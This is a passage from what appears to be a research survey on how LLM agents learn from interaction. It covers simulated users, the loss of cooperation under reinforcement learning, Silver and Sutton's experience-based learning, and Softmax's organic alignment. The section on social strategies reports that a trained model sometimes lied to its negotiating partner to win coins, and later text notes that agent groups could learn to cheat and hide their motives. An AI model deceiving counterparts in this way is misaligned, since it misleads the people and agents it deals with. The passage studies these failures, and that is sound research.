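Most of these methods depend on language models that play users, as does UserRL, described in the previous section. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports that this is the norm when researchers train assistants in simulated conversations, and that the simulated users tend to be predictable, cooperative and clear. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that real users are often vague instead of cooperative.

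In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning a model to be a good assistant makes it bad at imitating users. A good assistant writes complete, orderly messages, while people leave things out, rephrase and lose interest. They trained a model, UserLM-8b, to predict the user's side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. On a measure of variety in opening messages, real users scored 94%, UserLM-8b 95% and GPT-4o 74%.

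An assistant's success with a simulated user can overstate how well it would do with people. GPT-4o succeeded at 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when it also played the user, but at 57.4% when UserLM-8b played the user. An assistant that practises with overly helpful simulated users might also learn to ask questions that real people would answer badly or find annoying.

Naous and colleagues built a better simulated user from a model that had only been pretrained than from one already fine-tuned as an assistant. Pretraining itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since text written by people gives a model some idea of how users behave. Training the model to be an assistant seems to hide this.

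UserLM-8b is limited because it is a form of behaviour cloning. Its training conversations contain what people typed but not what they wanted, so GPT-4o had to infer each user's aim. A realistic simulated user can give an assistant usefully harder practice, but someone still has to judge whether the assistant gave the user what they wanted.

Developers can also check simulated users against people directly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. The studies of CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM with real people also offer some reassurance, since both models did slightly better than their originals. Neither study shows how much better the assistants would have been if they had practised with more realistic simulated users.

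### How further training can remove cooperation

Interaction training can also undo useful behaviour a model learned earlier. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied games in which two players have partly conflicting goals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families initially showed some cooperation, which the researchers attribute to human norms learned in earlier training. After ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each player learned to maximise its own score, all of them defected.

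The researchers also designed a game in which two players can talk as they divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other. Each player knows only half of what determines who values the coins more, so they have to exchange information. Over many rounds, they do best by giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which averages 50 points per player. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the players told each other the truth and then both demanded all ten coins. When that happens, the game splits the coins equally and the average falls to 27.5. A model trained against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, sometimes lied about which player valued the coins more, and GPT-5 nano believed it.

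Rewarding each player with the sum of both scores fixed the loss of cooperation when they played each other. This gave them a shared goal, so the loss came from the separate rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. But a selfish player could easily exploit these cooperative players. That weakness matters little for an assistant that works only with its user, but much more for one that negotiates with strangers on the user's behalf.

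A method called Advantage Alignment worked better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if its advantage $A^1_t$ is positive, meaning that it turned out better for the player than expected. The new method adds a term for the other player's advantage $A^2_t$:

$$A^1_t + c\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for the player, and $c$ is a positive constant, 0.45 in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose defecting would gain the player 1 point and cost the other 3. If earlier rounds went well and the sum is 2, the total is $1 - 2.7 = -1.7$, so training discourages defection. If they went badly and the sum is −2, the total is 3.7 and training encourages it. The models learned tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. In the coin game, new models that trained against these players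 learned to cooperate with them, because exploiting them brought no benefit.

These experiments used small models and simple games, and did little to preserve the models' original behaviour. The published settings have no KL penalty for the prisoner's dilemma and a very weak one for the other games. A stronger penalty might have kept more of the cooperation the models started with, but the researchers didn't test this.

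## Should agents do without pretraining altogether?

Piche and colleagues' models easily lost the cooperation they had learned from human text. If other models can lose it as easily, perhaps agents should build on something other than human text. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. The research lab Softmax wants them to learn cooperation from each other.

There is strong evidence from some games that an agent can become more capable without human data. This is easily confused with the claim that an agent can become a good partner for people without such data, which that evidence does little to support.

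### Do human data hold agents back?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can't take an agent far beyond what people already know. They see a similar limit in human ratings, because the rater usually judges an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert reading a cake recipe may reject an odd combination of ingredients that people would have enjoyed, and training then discourages the agent from suggesting it.

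The best evidence comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning first from human games and then from self-play. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day of training, so playing Go well is quite a different skill from playing it like a person.

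This shows that an agent can learn Go without human data, but not that human data would have limited it. The 2016 program was trained on human games and still surprised experts with a move that it estimated a human would play only one time in 10,000. In the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a move with that prior probability becomes as likely as the usual one if its reward is higher by $9.2\beta$, or 0.92 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Human data would keep an agent away only from ideas that people would practically never have, and developers can weaken or drop the penalty.

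Silver and Sutton's main example from mathematics also began with human data. AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then produced about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. This supports the claim that agents can learn from experience after training on human data, which is weaker than the claim that they can learn without it.

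### Rewards from the world, steered by the user

An agent without human ratings needs another source of reward. Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements such as exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate. The user states a goal, and a neural network selects the measurements that count towards it. The agent learns to increase the resulting reward, while the user's feedback adjusts how the network calculates it.

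A simple version would give each measured change $x_i$ a weight $\phi_i$:

$$r_\phi = \sum_i \phi_i\, x_i$$

Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the agent at first gives equal weight to an extra thousand steps a day and an extra hour of sleep.

| Plan | Change in steps (thousands) | Change in sleep (hours) | Reward with equal weights | Reward if sleep counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
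| Long runs before work | +4 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Evening walks | +1.5 | +0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The agent recommends the runs. The user complains of being exhausted, the weight on sleep goes up, and the agent switches to the walks.

This gives the agent more data than rating each suggestion would. A fitness tracker that takes a reading every minute provides 10,080 readings a week, while the user may complain only once. The agent therefore gets plenty of evidence about how to change the measurements, but very little about which ones matter to the user. The weights play much the same role as the hidden goal $\theta$ in an assistance game, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to them too. "I'm exhausted" could mean too little sleep, too much running or a bad week at work, and the agent needs some prior knowledge of people to choose between these.

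The agent also needs to know what "exhausted" means. An agent that had never encountered human language could ask for a score from 1 to 10 instead, but a score carries at most 3.3 bits of information and doesn't identify the problem. So Silver and Sutton's proposal works best for an agent that already understands people fairly well. Their essay allows for a mixture of human data and experience, so developers wouldn't have to discard pretraining.

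The adjustable reward is also meant to keep an agent from pursuing the wrong measurement too far, because unhappy users would change the reward. This should work for early-morning runs, whose effects the user feels the next day. It is less likely to work when the harm appears slowly or affects somebody else.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver has since gone further, predicting in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that the attempt to build superintelligence out of language models will fail. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, instead aims to use reinforcement learning to build "superlearners" that surpass human intelligence in many fields.

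The company has plenty of money to try this. Fortune (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest ever seed investment. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a deal to train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September, Ineffable confirmed several senior hires but declined to say more. It doesn't seem to have published any results, so the case for its approach still depends mostly on Silver's earlier work on games.

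Sutton is pursuing a different version of the idea at Oak Lab, which he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sequoia Capital's interview page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating what it knows.

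This is a good argument for learning after deployment, especially for an assistant, because its user will change in ways no training set can capture. But it counts against practice in simulation as well as pretraining on text, and it doesn't show that an agent should start without pretraining. A pretrained agent could also keep learning, if its developers can stop new learning from erasing what it already knows. Sutton and Javed think that problem can be solved.

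### Softmax and organic alignment

The AI lab Softmax starts from cooperation rather than ability. It is led by Emmett Shear, who co-founded Twitch and briefly ran OpenAI in 2023. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, uses the cells of a body as a model for cooperation. Liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs but share the goal of keeping the organism healthy. Softmax calls this organic alignment and hopes AI agents and people can learn something similar.

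It contrasts this with making an AI obey a person or a set of rules. Control of that kind works until the person or the rules are wrong, and Softmax argues that this becomes more likely as the AI becomes smarter. The plan is to grow cooperation in stages:

1. Agents train together by reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds until small groups learn to align with each other.
2. Each successful group acts as a larger and more capable agent.
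3. The larger agents provide a harder social world in which new agents learn to align at a greater scale.
4. Softmax repeats this until the agents are capable enough to align with people.

The lab's early code gives a more concrete idea of the first stage. Metta AI, its open-source project, trains agents in a grid world where they collect diamonds, turn them into energy and spend the energy at an altar for rewards. They can also share energy, or attack each other and steal. Each pair of agents has a kinship score, and close kin share more of each other's rewards. A simple way to write this is

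$$\tilde r_i = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} k_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is what agent $i$ earns itself and $k_{ij}$ is its kinship with agent $j$. Suppose that giving away some energy costs one agent 1 point and earns another 3. The gift raises the giver's total if their kinship is above one third. Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, which explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. With a stranger, whose kinship is zero, the agent does better to keep the energy or steal more.

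The designers set the kinship scores, so the agents here learn what to do once they share a goal, but not when to share one. The project planned to add a kind of mate selection, in which agents give something up to share each other's future rewards. That would be closer to what Softmax says it studies, which is how agents learn "when and how to share goals".

### What Softmax has published

Softmax has published code, games and a way to measure teamwork. Its *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes teams put together at random from many people's agents. In the first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents gather materials and assemble objects called hearts, and can communicate only through movement and a few emoji. According to Softmax's *CoGames*, the main measure is how much an agent improves its team's score compared with a replacement. If teams average 12 hearts with the agent and 9 with an ordinary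 substitute, the agent adds 3 hearts.

Evidence that the training method works is harder to find. Softmax's *Essays and research* appears to list only essays, including two that Shear and David Bloomin added in October 2026. The technical overview of how multi-agent training produces cooperation is a July 2025 talk, listed under Softmax's interviews. No published experiment seems to show groups of agents merging into larger ones, or agents trained this way cooperating with people.

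In practice, Softmax has also moved towards pretrained models.

| Project | What controls the agents | Pretrained language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Metta, the original grid world | Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning | None mentioned |
| CoGames, the benchmark's first software | Small trained networks or hand-written rules | Not required |
| Coglet, a player for *Cogs vs Clips* | Hand-written rules at every step, with advice from Claude | Yes |
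| Coworld, the current platform | Whatever entrants submit | Often |

Metta AI's *Coglet* consults Claude only about 14 times in a game of 10,000 steps. After the game, a second Claude program reads what the player recorded and improves the player's code, much as Chirra and colleagues' language models wrote and revised game-playing policies. Softmax has since retired the CoGames software, including its training commands (*cogames*, 2026). In *Train, eval, test, repeat*, Softmax now invites people to enter their coding agents and compare Claude with Codex, though they can still train their own model. Several of the 44 games in Softmax's *Observatory* are specifically for language models, such as one in which players negotiate, vote and tax each other. Others suit reinforcement learning agents.

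Organic alignment doesn't depend on starting from scratch, since one of the lab's essays makes a case for pretraining first. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) points out that language models learned to program by reading code, but became much more reliable once they practised on problems with checkable answers. He expects the same of cooperation, arguing that models have read a lot about trust and bargaining and now need practice in games where reputation and broken promises have consequences. He calls this reinforcement learning from social evolution, but reports no model trained this way.

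### Could people join in?

Agents that learn only from each other may settle on conventions that people don't share, as DORA's failure in seven-player Diplomacy suggests. Softmax's random teams should help, because an agent can't rely on one familiar partner. Cross-Environment Cooperation also trained agents without any human data, and they worked fairly well with people in unfamiliar kitchens.

But random teams protect only against conventions that differ within the group. Suppose nine in ten agents in a league pass on the left in a corridor. An agent that goes left will succeed with 90% of partners, while a person who goes right will succeed with 10% and look like a terrible teammate. Softmax says it will include people in the benchmark later, which will make the measure much more informative about human partners.

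The poll in Agarwal's essay shows what could go wrong. Everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives, and otherwise only those who pressed red survive. Red is always safe for the person pressing it, so a group of agents could learn to press it every time and never lose a member. Suppose they vote with people, 52% of whom press blue. If the agents make up a tenth of the voters, the share of blue falls to 46.8%, and every person who pressed blue dies. Without the agents, nobody would have died. To avoid this, the agents needed to know what people tend to do, not to reason better.

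### Learning language and norms late

Softmax plans to introduce people at the last stage, so agents trained from scratch would have to learn human language and manners after forming their own habits. In Lowe and colleagues' language games, that order worked worse than the reverse. Trial and error alone would also almost never produce a sensible English sentence.

A defender of agents without pretraining could reply that joining a group is a skill. Someone who has lived in five countries may pick up the customs of a sixth quickly, and Lowe and colleagues' agents had no such practice. Very capable agents might plausibly also learn English quickly by reading, but that would mean training on a large body of human text. The disagreement would then be about when to use human data. Training on it late might preserve some original ideas, but the agents could be hard for people to understand or correct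 until then.

### Whose goal do the agents share?

Agents could form a close, flourishing group that has no interest in people, just as cells in a body cooperate with each other but not with the bacteria they kill. Softmax responds that the group will eventually include people, and that shared goals arise when individuals depend on each other. But the agents may depend on people less as they become more capable. Agarwal acknowledges that human cooperation has produced slavery and factory farming, and that groups of AI agents could get better at cheating and hiding their motives.

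Learning to share goals with other agents also doesn't remove the problem of working out what a person wants. A designer could add a person to the game and give every agent a high kinship with them, but the kinship formula would then include the person's reward. The rules of the game define each agent's reward $r_j$, while nobody can write down a person's reward in the same way. The agents would have to infer it from what the person says and does, which is the original problem of the assistance game.

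Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. He compares its failures to cancer, in which a cell stops serving the body, and the failures of controlled AI to coups. The comparison is a fair argument against relying on control alone, but it doesn't show that organic alignment would fail less often than control or in ways that are easier to fix.

### Would a fresh start avoid human faults?

The best safety argument for leaving out human data is probably that the agent couldn't copy the lies, prejudice and stories about AI turning against people that human text contains. Tice and colleagues showed that such stories can affect how a model answers.

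The case for doing without pretraining covers only faults that agents learn by imitation. Rewards can teach the same behaviour without any human example. Where stealing brings more energy than sharing, an agent that has never heard of theft can discover it within a few games. Some of Piche and colleagues' models learned to lie for profit despite pretraining on human text. An agent with no human data would have the same incentive, and would never have read why people object to lying.
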